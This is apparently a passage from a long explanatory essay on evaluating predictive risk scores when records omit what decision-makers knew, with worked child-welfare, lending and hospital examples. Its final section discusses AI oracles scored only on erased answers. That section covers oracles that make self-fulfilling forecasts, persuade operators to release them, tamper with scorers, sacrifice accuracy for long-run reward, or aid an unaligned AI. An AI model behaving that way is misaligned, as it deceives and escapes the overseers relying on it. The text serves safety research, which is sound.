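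As of April 2024, the county still said the tool predicts removal within two years. Its current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of harm within two years, so readers could mistake a forecast of removal for one of injury or neglect. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado have adopted similar tools.

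### Trials of the tools

The trial by Grimon and Mills took place in one of those Colorado counties, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer. Its tool also predicts removal within two years. For 17 months from November 2020, the county randomly chose which households' scores its screening teams could see. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial included 4,681 children.

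Among the 3,431 children referred in the first year, those whose scores were available had 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.15 per child compared with 0.21. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 6% to 51%. Visits with an explicit maltreatment code were rare and did not change detectably. Grimon and Mills chose the first-year group after registering their plan but report that the main hospital results also held in the full sample. They also found that harm became more equal across racial groups, though only about 140 of these children were recorded as Black.

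The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. Their notes suggest that having a summary of the family's history let them pay more attention to the new allegation and to which adult had custody. The trial is good evidence for showing workers this score, but it can't show which outcome a score should predict, because no team saw a score that estimated the risk if a family were not investigated.

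The control households were in effect a holdout. But if they contained half the children, only about 50 of those children were removed from home during the trial, which is too few to train a model with several hundred features. When the trial ended, the county made scores available for every family.

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized whether Northampton County supervisors saw a risk score for 4,752 child referrals. Showing the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

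If a tool predicts removal, a rise in placements like this one would make its high scores partly self-fulfilling, and naive updating would then raise them further. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) instead found fewer removals after investigations once the tool was in use, although a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other changes. If the tool did cause the fall, retraining on the newer records would lower the scores of the families it had helped.

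## When the records omit what the decision-maker knew

The estimates from Allegheny County depend on exchangeability, which fails if screeners acted on signs of risk that the records leave out. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls with identical records. In half of them, the caller mentions a danger sign, such as a recent threat, that nobody writes down. Without an investigation, 60% of the families with the sign will be reported again, compared with 20% of the others, so the average risk is 40%. Screeners investigate 80% of the calls with the sign and 20% of the rest.

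| | With the sign | Without it | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvestigated calls | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Re-referrals among them | 60 | 80 | 140 (28%) |
| Investigated calls | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Re-referrals if nobody had investigated them | 240 | 20 | 260 (52%) |

The danger sign is a hidden confounder because it influenced both the decision and the outcome. An analyst sees only the last column, without its bottom entry, and estimates that the risk without an investigation is 28%.

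Inverse-propensity weighting gives the same answer. Half of all calls went uninvestigated, so each of those counts twice, which gives 280 re-referrals per 1,000 calls, or 28%. A doubly robust estimator also gives 28%. Its outcome model predicts 28% for every call, which matches the rate among the uninvestigated ones, so there is no error to correct. More data only narrows the analyst's 95% interval around the wrong number, from about 24% to 32% with 1,000 calls to 27.6% to 28.4% with 100,000.

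### What the records still allow

The analyst does know that the 500 uninvestigated calls led to 140 re-referrals. If nobody had investigated the other 500, they would have led to between 0 and 500 more. The average risk without investigation is therefore between 14% and 64%, whatever the screeners knew.

To narrow this range, she has to assume something about the investigated families, for example that screeners picked out riskier families, but that these were at most twice as risky as the families they left alone. The risk in the investigated half is then between 28% and 56%, and the average for all calls is between 28% and 42%. This range contains the true average of 40%, because the investigated families were 1.86 times as risky (52% compared with 28%). With a limit of 1.5, her range would have been 28% to 35%, which excludes the true average.

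Sensitivity analysis repeats such a calculation with weaker and weaker assumptions to see when a conclusion fails. Suppose the agency wants to investigate calls like these only if their average risk is above 35%. Based on the records, it seems the agency should not investigate them, but that conclusion holds only if the investigated families were less than 1.5 times as risky as the others. Someone who knows how screeners work can judge whether that is believable, which is easier than judging whether exchangeability holds exactly.

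### Bounding the outcomes nobody saw

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For cases with features x, let μ(x) be the risk among those whose outcome the agency observed, and let δ(x) be the number of points by which the risk is higher among the rest. The risk for all such cases is

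μ(x) + (share unobserved) · δ(x),

which in the example is 28% + 0.5 × 24 points = 40%. Exchangeability amounts to setting δ(x) to zero. Rambachan and colleagues instead ask the analyst for a lower and an upper limit on δ(x), which may differ from one kind of case to another.

One way to set the bounds is to limit the ratio of the two risks, as in the example. Another is to use a related outcome that is recorded for everyone. A bank can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, but it may see whether he defaulted on a credit card. Suppose that 5% of refused applicants defaulted on their cards, and that card and loan outcomes agree for 90% of approved applicants. If the two outcomes would also agree for 90% of refused applicants, between 5% and 15% of refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan.

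Random assignment of cases, which made it possible to compare lenient and strict judges, also puts limits on the average risk. Suppose the hotline assigns calls to screeners at random, and one screener investigates only 15% of calls with the danger sign and 5% of the others. She leaves 90% of her calls uninvestigated, and the uninvestigated calls that lead to a re-referral make up 35% of all her calls. The unknown outcomes for the 10% she investigated can add at most 10 points, so the average risk without investigation is between 35% and 45%. The range doesn't depend on any assumption about how risky the investigated families were.

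Rambachan and colleagues estimate the limits for each kind of case with a two-stage doubly robust method like the one for runtime confounding. The method makes the estimated limits more accurate, but it can't show whether the analyst chose the right assumption.

### How much the assumption matters at a bank

Rambachan and colleagues tried the method on 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of the loans defaulted within five months. Hidden confounding could come from the applicants as well as the bank, since someone with a better offer elsewhere might turn the loan down.

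They compared an ordinary score, trained on the funded loans, with a cautious one that gives each applicant the highest risk compatible with a twofold limit. The cautious score raises the estimated risk most for the kinds of applicants who seldom received loans. If the bank funded the safest third of applications under each score, the two scores would lead to different decisions on 10.1% of all applications. The comparison shows how much the decisions depend on the assumption, but it doesn't show which score is better.

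For the ordinary score, the paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.143 under exchangeability, and between 0.138 and 0.182 under the twofold limit. These figures look like square roots of the mean squared error, because giving every loan a 2% risk would already produce a mean squared error of about 0.02, and the square root of that is 0.14. If they are, the score predicts individual defaults hardly better than giving every loan the same risk.

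Under exchangeability, the error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. Rambachan and colleagues calculate that this gap could disappear only if the analysis allowed unfunded applicants to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. But the gap may mean only that poorer applicants default more often, which raises this kind of error even if the score works equally well for them. The score's AUROC was almost the same for poorer applicants (0.616) as for richer ones (0.603).

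It's hard to say whether a ratio of 1.69 is plausible. At Monedo, the online lender that granted some loans at random, refused applicants would have fallen behind on payments about twice as often as approved ones. But part of that difference came from features on the application, and only the rest counts as hidden confounding.

### Comparing two rules

An agency may only need to know whether a new rule performs better than its present one, not how accurate the new rule is. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that, when making this comparison, the agency can ignore missing outcomes wherever the two rules agree.

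Suppose a county investigated 500 of 1,000 calls, and a new rule would drop 50 of these and investigate 50 others instead. A decision is correct if the agency investigates a family that would otherwise be reported again, or leaves alone one that would not. Of the 50 calls the new rule adds, 30 led to re-referrals and 20 did not, so the rule gains 30 correct decisions and loses 20. The records don't show what would have happened to the 500 investigated families without an investigation. However, both rules investigate 450 of them, and those families add the same number of correct decisions to each rule's total. Only the 50 dropped calls leave the difference uncertain, so the new rule could make anything from 40 fewer correct decisions to 60 more. Bounding each rule's accuracy separately would ignore this overlap and give a range from 490 fewer to 510 more.

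That range still includes zero, so the county needs either an assumption about the 50 families or more data on calls like theirs. *Hidden Tails* addresses data collection for lenders worried about their worst losses. It ranks groups of applicants by how much uncertainty a newly observed outcome would remove per unit of cost.

### Decisions that are safe in the worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, look for a decision rule without first estimating anyone's risk. They compare each candidate rule with a baseline, usually current practice or treating nobody. A rule's regret is how much worse it does than the baseline, and they choose the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest.

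Their assumption limits how strongly hidden factors influenced past decisions. Call the limit Λ. If Λ is 2, hidden information can at most double or halve the odds of the decision that someone received, compared with the odds predicted from the records. A record with an inverse-propensity weight of W could then have a true weight anywhere between

1 + (W − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ · (W − 1).

For a weight of 2 and a limit of 2, the range is 1.5 to 3. For each candidate rule, the analyst gives every record the weight within its range that makes the rule look worst, then picks the rule that does best under these worst-case weights.

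Suppose that, among the 1,000 calls, re-referrals followed 20% of those investigated and 28% of the others. Investigating everyone then seems to lower the risk by 8 points. With Λ = 2, the least favourable weights put the risk at 33% if the agency investigates everyone and 16% if it investigates no one. An analyst whose baseline is to investigate no one would therefore keep to it, as she would at any Λ above about 1.25.

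In this example that would be a serious mistake. Suppose investigation lowers the risk of re-referral from 60% to 22.5% for families with the danger sign and from 20% to 10% for the rest. These figures are consistent with the 20% on record, and investigating everyone would prevent about 24 re-referrals per 100 calls. Screeners chose the riskiest families to investigate, so the records make investigation look less useful than it is, but the method guards equally against an error in the other direction.

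The result can therefore depend on the baseline. If the analyst's baseline had been to investigate everyone, the same data would have given her no reason to stop. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes the rule with the best worst-case outcome from the rule with the best worst-case gain over a baseline. The two rules are the same without hidden confounding but can differ when it is present.

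Kallus and Zhou prove that their rule will do no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, if Λ is large enough and the baseline is among the rules considered. This guarantee suits a hospital that already has a safe standard treatment, but is less reassuring for a child welfare agency, where doing nothing can be dangerous.

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit outcomes because they find it hard to reason about how hidden factors affected the choices of judges, doctors or managers, especially when several people decided in turn. However, a limit on how hidden factors affect decisions also implies a limit on outcomes. If hidden information changes the odds of a decision by at most a factor of Λ, the risk among unobserved cases is between 1/Λ and Λ times the risk among observed ones. With Λ = 2, the average risk in the example is between 21%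 and 42%. Kallus and Zhou's weights give a wider range, from 16% to 44%. Later work such as *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) keeps their assumption but aims for the narrowest range consistent with the data.

### Comparisons with randomized trials

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, examined hormone therapy after menopause in an observational study and in a trial that assigned the therapy at random. In the observational study, women who had chosen the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that the researchers stopped that part of the programme early. Kallus and Zhou report that prescriptions then fell by 80%. A common explanation for the conflicting results is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the records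 did not fully capture.

Kallus and Zhou tested their cautious method on these data, learning treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, from which they subtracted an invented bonus for treated women to represent the therapy's other benefits. With a moderate bonus, rules from standard methods led to worse outcomes than treating nobody, while the cautious rules led to better ones for certain values of Λ. With a small bonus, the cautious method avoided harm but produced no improvement. With a large bonus, it did worse than the standard methods because it treated too few women. The confounding was real, but the researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the results don't show how often caution helps.

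The analyst also has to choose Λ. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded feature in turn to see how much the predicted odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most features changed the odds by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, though age changed them by more. But *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that such comparisons cannot rule out hidden confounding. In the hotline example, the danger sign raises the odds of investigation from 1:1 to 4:1, and no recorded feature would reveal this to the analyst.

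A small trial can supply better evidence. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) compares the effect found in a trial with the range of effects that the observational records allow at each value of Λ. If the trial result lies outside the range for a given Λ, the confounding must be stronger than that value. In the hotline example, a trial would show that investigation lowers the risk by about 24 points, and the records allow an effect that large only if Λ is at least 1.8. The true value is 4, but the method gives only a minimum because strong confounding can have a modest effect on the average. The method also requires that investigation work equally well in the trial and in ordinary practice for families with the same features.

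Even a long list of recorded factors may not be enough if one of them is badly measured. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) uses data from a randomized study by Keller and colleagues, who created an observational version by dropping participants whose assigned treatment didn't match their preference, so that those who remained had in effect chosen their treatment. Ten recorded characteristics were available to correct for this, including a test of mathematical ability, but inverse-propensity estimates were still far from the randomized result and had wide intervals. A model that treated ability as an unseen trait, measured imperfectly by the test, recovered the randomized result. A screener's written rating of danger is also an imperfect measure of what she heard, so recording it doesn't guarantee exchangeability.

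None of these individual cases shows how large the error usually is in lending or child welfare. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes a growing body of similar comparisons, in which researchers look for groups of patients for whom trial results and records disagree. It also cites work by Fawkes and colleagues on the limits of using a trial to confirm or refute observational findings.

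### When only some of the records are incomplete

Agencies often record more about the families they act on than about those they don't. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (Kiani, Barton and colleagues, 2023) studies decisions about whether to remove a child from home. Records of removed children include details such as disability and mental health, which are missing for children who stayed. The aim is to predict what would happen to any child who stays at home.

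Kiani and colleagues' solution relies on "short-stayers", children whom an agency removed but returned within 30 days. These children have full records and spent nearly all of the following months at home. The researchers assume that the agency returned them because the removal was a mistake, not because conditions at home had improved.

The same idea works for the 1,000 calls if investigators write down the danger sign whenever they open a case. Suppose supervisors cancelled 50 investigations before anyone visited the family. Of these, 40 had the sign and 24 of them led to re-referrals (60%), while 10 lacked it and 2 of them did (20%). If these rates apply to all investigated calls, then without an investigation those calls would have led to 400 × 60% + 100 × 20% = 260 re-referrals. Adding the 140 on record gives 400 in 1,000, the correct 40%.

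The method therefore identifies the outcome for every investigated family only if each kind of family had some chance of a cancellation and, after accounting for the written details, cancellation was unrelated to risk. The first condition is doubtful because agencies are unlikely to return the children in greatest danger within a month. The second could also fail if supervisors cancelled the less worrying cases. If only 40% of the cancelled cases with the sign led to re-referrals as a result, the estimate would fall to 32%.

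A brief removal may also change what happens later. Kiani and colleagues allow for this by replacing the short-stayers' actual outcomes with predictions from a model of children who stayed at home. But that model uses only the features recorded for everyone, so a second model trained on its predictions cannot learn how the extra details affect risk, and learning this was the reason for using short-stayers. The short-stayers' actual outcomes contain that information, but are suitable only if the removal had little effect.

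Kiani and colleagues used records from eight American states. They tested their models on children who had stayed at home in a state where such children often suffered further maltreatment, after training the models on other states. The mean squared error was 0.80 for a model trained only on children who stayed at home and 0.68 for the doubly robust version of the new method. If the outcome is coded as 0 or 1, both did far worse than giving every child a 50% risk, which has an error of 0.25. In a second test the errors were 0.83 and 0.26 respectively, but that test is less independent because it evaluates models against the short-stayers' estimated outcomes after training them on the same estimates.

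### Cases on either side of a threshold

Suppose an agency investigates every call that scores 70 or more and no others. Families who score 69 and 70 are nearly alike, so a danger sign missing from the records should be about equally common in both groups. Regression discontinuity compares the outcomes of such groups. If re-referrals follow 30% of calls just below the threshold and 18% of those just above it, the risk of re-referral at a score of about 70 is 30% without an investigation and 18% with one, even if the records leave out important facts.

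The comparison identifies both outcomes only for families near the threshold, not for a call that scores 95. It also fails if staff can move a score across the threshold because of something they know. If supervisors can override the rule, as they can in Allegheny County, the jump at the threshold measures the effect of the tool's recommendation, which is usually smaller than the effect of an investigation.

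Updating the model creates a further problem, because a 12% score may not mean the same thing in June as it did in January, and the June score depends on how earlier patients fared after treatment. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, extend the method to cases where both the model and the threshold change. For each patient, they calculate the score that every version of the model would have given and its distance from the threshold then in force. They call these scores "counterfactual risks", although they are not counterfactual outcomes. Patients with similar sets of scores are comparable even if they arrived at different times, and only some of them were treated.

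To estimate the effect at a given score, Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Compress each patient's set of scores into a few numbers, since successive versions of a model usually give similar results.
2. Model the outcome as a smooth function of these numbers, separately for treated and untreated patients.
3. Predict both outcomes for patients whose current score is close to the chosen value, and average the difference.

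They tested the method on simulated programmes to prevent heart disease, with 3,000 patients whose features came from an American health survey. The table shows one run of each simulation, with effects measured at the final threshold.

| What changes | Outcome | Estimated effect (95% interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, to refer 30% of patients | Attending a prevention visit | 24.0 points (19.3 to 28.8) | 24.7 points |
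| Threshold, for a new drug | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.0 (−3.1 to −1.0) | −1.7 |
| Threshold, to treat only where the benefit is large enough | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −3.0 (−3.9 to −2.0) | −2.7 |
| Model, recalibrated to recent outcomes | Cardiovascular events | 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 points |
| Model, with race and gender removed | Cardiovascular events | 12.8 points (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 points |

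The estimates were less accurate in the two runs where the model itself changed, exceeding the true effect by more than 40%. (The effects on cardiovascular events are positive, as if treatment caused them, which may be due to coding.) Over 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, the method had less bias and a lower mean squared error than four alternatives, including inverse-propensity weighting.

A moving threshold also widens the range of scores a hospital can learn about. In the first simulation the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%, so patients with scores in between received a referral early but not later. But Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise against frequent changes because the model may then follow chance variations and a single patient can have too much influence on later scores. They also note that the design usually needs more patients than a randomized trial, since only those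 near the threshold contribute much information.

The largest difficulty for retraining is that the method, like reusing an old trial, assumes that patients and their response to treatment have not changed. If they have, a hospital can still compare patients on either side of the current threshold, but it can use only recent records and will have far fewer of them.

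## Oracles scored only when their answers are erased

The scores in the earlier sections distorted their own training data by accident, but a more capable AI system might learn to choose its predictions for their effects. This concern applies even to an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Researchers proposed this restriction as a way to benefit from a very capable system while limiting its control. But people act on the answers, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy may be able to earn that reward by giving answers that cause the outcomes they predict.

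*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts share prices and receives its reward after traders have seen the prediction. It could predict that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If traders trust the system enough, the company may go bankrupt, and the prediction earns full reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. They assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from its restrictions, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises an ordinary reward would then give such an answer to any question.

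### How erasure works

The procedure for a single question has four steps:

1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle commits to an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure, E, takes place. The probability is small.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
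4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E],

where S is the scoring rule. Persuading readers to release the oracle adds nothing to this, because the episode has ended with a reward of zero before they start reading. When the answer does earn a reward, nobody has read it, so F does not depend on o.

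To make honesty the best policy, the operators also need a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score to the true average of F. For any smooth, strictly convex function g, one such rule is

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

Let m be the average of F when nobody reads the answer, E(F | E). The expected score is then g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is at most g(m), and only the answer o = m achieves it.

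With g(o) = o², the rule becomes F² − (F − o)². If nobody reads the oracle's answer, the oracle cannot influence F², so this rule has the same effect as penalising the squared error. The two rules differ once people read the answer. Suppose a company will earn 4.2 plus 0.6 times whatever the oracle forecasts. A forecast of 10.5 is exactly right and scores 110. A forecast of 20 produces a profit of 16.2, so it is wrong by 3.8, but it scores 248 because it raised the profit. An oracle scored on answers that people read could therefore gain from a false forecast, even under a rule that normally rewards honesty.

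The operators have to choose randomly which answers to erase, for the same reason that a hospital has to choose its holdout at random. If they erased only answers to unimportant questions, the oracle would get no reliable feedback on the important ones.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies' profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. A published forecast is partly self-fulfilling and changes a company's profit to 70% of that original amount plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from erased answers.

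The error on erased answers fell to zero, but the error on read answers did not. For a company with an unread profit of c, the trained network forecasts c, and when people read that forecast, the profit becomes 0.7c + 0.6c = 1.3c. A self-consistent forecast, one that comes true after people read it, must satisfy p = 0.7c + 0.6p, which gives p = 1.75c.

| Profit if nobody reads a forecast | Oracle's forecast | Profit once people read it | Self-consistent forecast |
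|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 20.8 | 28 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

The final error on read answers follows from the profit rule. Each forecast is too low by 0.3c, so its squared error is 0.09c². The squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 25 average 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1, and a typical read forecast is off by about 4.4. More training cannot reduce this error, because the network already predicts its target perfectly.

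Under naive updating, a network that started with a forecast of 6 and retrained on the profits that followed each forecast would instead predict 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and approach 10.5. It would get there by fitting its data, without any plan to influence the company.

The experiment confirms that a network trained on outcomes from cases where no one read its forecast learns to predict outcomes in such cases. It does not test the safety claim, because this network had no model of its readers and no way to learn that its forecasts affected them.

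### A random sample of questions

The design is closer to ordinary practice than the description of an oracle that seeks reward and might escape suggests. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes it as supervised learning, in which a model adjusts its answers towards known correct ones. The model keeps learning after deployment, and a random draw decides which questions become training examples. "Erasure" means only that the draw has picked the current question. People may look at the question while they find the correct answer, but they must not see the model's answer until training on it has finished.

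Paul Christiano had already described a closely related procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Under counterfactual oversight, a system tries to do what a human evaluator would rate highly, but the evaluator rates only a random sample of its decisions. For example, an assistant that sorts expense claims could learn from the one decision in a hundred that an accountant reviews. The sample is drawn after the system decides, so the system cannot behave well only in the cases under review.

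Christiano's reasons are mainly that training data go out of date and can contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use, and have little to do with manipulation. If the training cases are a random sample of the cases the system meets, and the system cannot predict which will be drawn, it cannot tell training cases from the others when it answers. Christiano expects less demanding methods to be good enough in most cases. He values the idea because it offers an almost perfectly robust method with reasonable overhead, so a shortage of representative training data need not prevent supervised learning from working for very capable systems.

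This guarantee applies to the questions but not to what happens after people read the answers. The 26 companies were the same in both conditions, and the forecasts still missed by 4.4 once investors had seen them. The guarantee also covers only average performance. Suppose an oracle gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, and the operators erase 1% of answers. In 100,000 questions, people will read about ten dangerous answers, but the chance that at least one reaches the automated scorer is only about 10%. A random sample of this size can measure ordinary errors well but is unlikely to include a rare answer that does great harm.

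### Two ways to model an unread answer

Everitt and colleagues represent the two setups with causal diagrams. In the share price example, one arrow runs from the prediction to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the system can raise its reward by changing the world. Their diagram for the counterfactual oracle is a twin network, which contains two copies of the world with the same background conditions. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward is based on comparing the answer with the outcome in the other. No arrow leads from the answer to that outcome, so the system has no incentive to influence it.

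A real oracle never observes both copies for the same question. Random erasure deals with this by sampling the unread world on some questions and the read world on the rest. The diagram also describes an idealised system that acts as if maximising its reward. Everitt and colleagues adopt this view because it helps predict behaviour, but note that it leaves out problems such as limited reasoning ability.

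Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle that never has to erase an answer meant for users. It uses everything it has observed to learn how the world responds to its answers. It then builds a separate planning model in which people always see a blank screen, works out which answer would score best there, and displays that answer in the real world.

Holtman points out that the real records contain no blank screens. Positivity therefore fails, as it does when a fraud model blocks every suspicious charge. Extrapolating from the records could give the wrong answer, as it does for the company whose profit is 6 when no one reads the forecast. Forecasts of 5, 6 and 7 lead to profits of 7.2, 7.8 and 8.4, and a straight line through these points gives 4.2 for a forecast of zero. The correct figure for a blank screen is still 6, because investors would treat a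 forecast of zero as bad news but learn nothing from a blank screen.

As a substitute for erasing answers, Holtman suggests using occasions when people saw only an unrelated answer. If an oracle spent Monday answering questions about rainfall, investors saw no prediction about the company that day, just as if it had been erased. This works if such occasions are common and otherwise similar. Real erasures give the same information without that assumption, and Holtman compares them to the exploratory actions that other learning systems take.

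### When another answer gets through

An erasure hides one answer, but people may get a forecast elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the two oracles' answers. The first oracle should predict E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. If its users always turn to a second oracle after an erasure, its reward depends instead on E(F | E₁), which usually includes the effect of reading the second answer.

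The company with an unread profit of 6 shows the size of the problem. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of erasure. The second oracle answers 6, since it earns a reward only when both answers have disappeared. Its answer gets through 90% of the time and raises the profit to 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is then 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62. If users keep asking new oracles until an answer gets through, the best answer p satisfies

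p = 0.9 · (4.2 + 0.6p) + 0.1 · p,

and the solution is 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that erasure was meant to avoid.

The same thing can happen when nobody breaks the rule. A participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's post points out that several organisations might each build their own oracle and draw their erasures independently. When one firm erases its answer, investors can usually read another firm's. Suppose two such oracles give the same forecast p for the company, and investors react to two copies of a forecast as they would to one. Each oracle learns from cases in which the other's answer is public 90% of the time, so

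p = 0.9 · (4.2 + 0.6p) + 0.1 · 6,

which gives about 9.5.

| Arrangement, with 10% erasure | Forecast | Profit once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| One oracle, no second asking | 6 | 7.8 |
| One further oracle after an erasure | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| New oracles until an answer gets through | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Two oracles with independent erasures | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Two oracles with simultaneous erasures | 6 | 7.8 |

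Cutting the erasure rate to 1% makes independent oracles worse, raising their forecast to about 10.4, because each then learns almost entirely from cases in which the other's answer is public. Using the same random draw for all the oracles fixes this, because their answers are then erased together. One company can easily do this with its own oracles, but it is hard to arrange between competitors, who may not know of each other's systems.

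Operators could instead score an oracle's answer only when every later answer to the same question has also been erased. If a question is asked three times and each answer has a 10% chance of being erased, this happens once in 1,000 times. People who have failed three times to get an answer may also behave unusually, so the oracle would be predicting an unusual situation. It is simpler to discourage users from asking again, for example by compensating them for erased answers.

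### When erasures are rare

Each erasure leaves a user without an answer, so operators have reason to keep erasures rare. At a rate of 1%, collecting 500 training examples takes 50,000 questions on average, and a question about next year's profits takes a year to score. Choosing the rate is like choosing the size of a holdout, except that a hospital can hold people out for a few months before each update, while an oracle's operators have to keep erasing answers for as long as they rely on the incentive.

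One way to address the shortage of data is to train the oracle first on historical events, which its answers cannot have affected, and use erasures only to keep it up to date. This is sensible for a profit forecaster, but for a very capable system it is unclear how training on the past will carry over to a setting where its answers have consequences.

Giving read answers a reward of zero creates another problem when erased answers are scored by minus the squared error. Suppose an oracle forecasts 10 for the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast. The forecast earns −16 if it is erased but 0, the same as a perfect forecast, if it is read. An ideal maximiser would still choose 6, because at a 1% erasure rate the average reward is −0.16 for 10 and 0 for 6. But a learning algorithm that treated every zero as feedback would receive about 99 false perfect scores for each real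 score, and might learn very slowly or not at all.

The remedy is to skip the training update whenever the answer is read. Armstrong and O'Rourke did this in their experiment, although their theory describes a reward of zero in that case. A system that reasons about its reward would still do better when its answer is read if scores are always negative, and when its answer is erased if scores are always positive. The oracle must therefore be unable to influence the random draw, as well as unable to predict it.

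### What the trained system may still pursue

Erasure removes the incentive to influence readers for a system that maximises only its reward for the current question. Training may not produce such a system, because systems with different aims can score equally well on the training examples. Researchers call this the problem of inner alignment. Wei Dai lists it among the problems that the design leaves unsolved, and considers it misleading of Armstrong and O'Rourke to conclude that their oracles are "both safe and useful".

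Wei Dai at first argued that cheating could not occur if a simple, secure program compared the oracle's answer with the correct one. Alex Turner objected that the program is still a physical system in the same world as the oracle. Training might produce a system that minimises the actual distance between its answer and the outcome, or one that minimises the number the scorer records. The two behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the scorer. Even the first might try to change the outcome if it found a way to act other than by answering. Wei Dai concluded that training would have to produce a system that minimises its error as though it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does, and called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

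Later questions can also give an oracle an incentive to influence outcomes. Suppose an oracle publishes a forecast of zero profit, and the forecast drives the company into bankruptcy. The next quarter's profit is then very easy to predict. An oracle that pursues only its current reward has no incentive to make later questions easier, but one that pursues its total reward might.

Changing the erasure rate gives little protection against false forecasts. Suppose the company would earn 6 on average, and even the best forecast would have an expected squared error of 4 each quarter. A forecast of zero adds 36 to the expected squared error if the operators erase it. If investors read it, the error in every later quarter is 0 instead of 4. Errors are scored only when an answer is erased, so making erasures rarer shrinks the expected loss and gains in nearly the same proportion. The false forecast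 lowers the total expected error after about nine quarters, whether the rate is 1% or 0.1%.

How likely this is depends on the training algorithm. One participant in the discussion imagines an algorithm that scrambles all of a model's parameters after each failure and keeps them after each success. If it runs long enough, it will arrive at a model that succeeds on every later question, by whatever means. Methods that train many models and copy those with the best long-run results similarly favor long-run success. Ordinary gradient descent instead adjusts the model to reduce its error on the current question, which discourages sacrificing accuracy now for an advantage later. Another participant replied that systems with longer-term aims might be simpler or easier for training to find. The discussion did not settle this, and no experiment has tested it on a capable oracle.

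Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways predictors could come to exploit their influence even if nobody trains them to. A model may have learned to search through possible answers for the one with the highest expected score. Selection between models, including commercial competition, may favour those whose predictions come true. And a model trained only on historical data may start to account for its effect on the outcome once deployed.

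Hudson also trained predictors in a toy environment until they had learned to manipulate, then compared two ways of correcting them. Removing the incentive to manipulate worked more slowly and less completely than a zero-sum score, which rewards a predictor only for being more accurate than its rivals. Because erasure also works by removing an incentive, the result suggests that operators should use it from the start and not rely on it to repair a model that has already learned to manipulate, though a toy environment is weak evidence about a capable system.

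The last concern is that an unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, may exist in the case where the oracle's answer is erased. The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. If such an AI controls the source used for scoring by the time the answer is scored, it can decide which answer scores highest. An oracle that predicts this will score best by giving whatever answer the AI would reward, perhaps instructions for building a copy of that AI. Most answers are not erased, so people would usually read those instructions.

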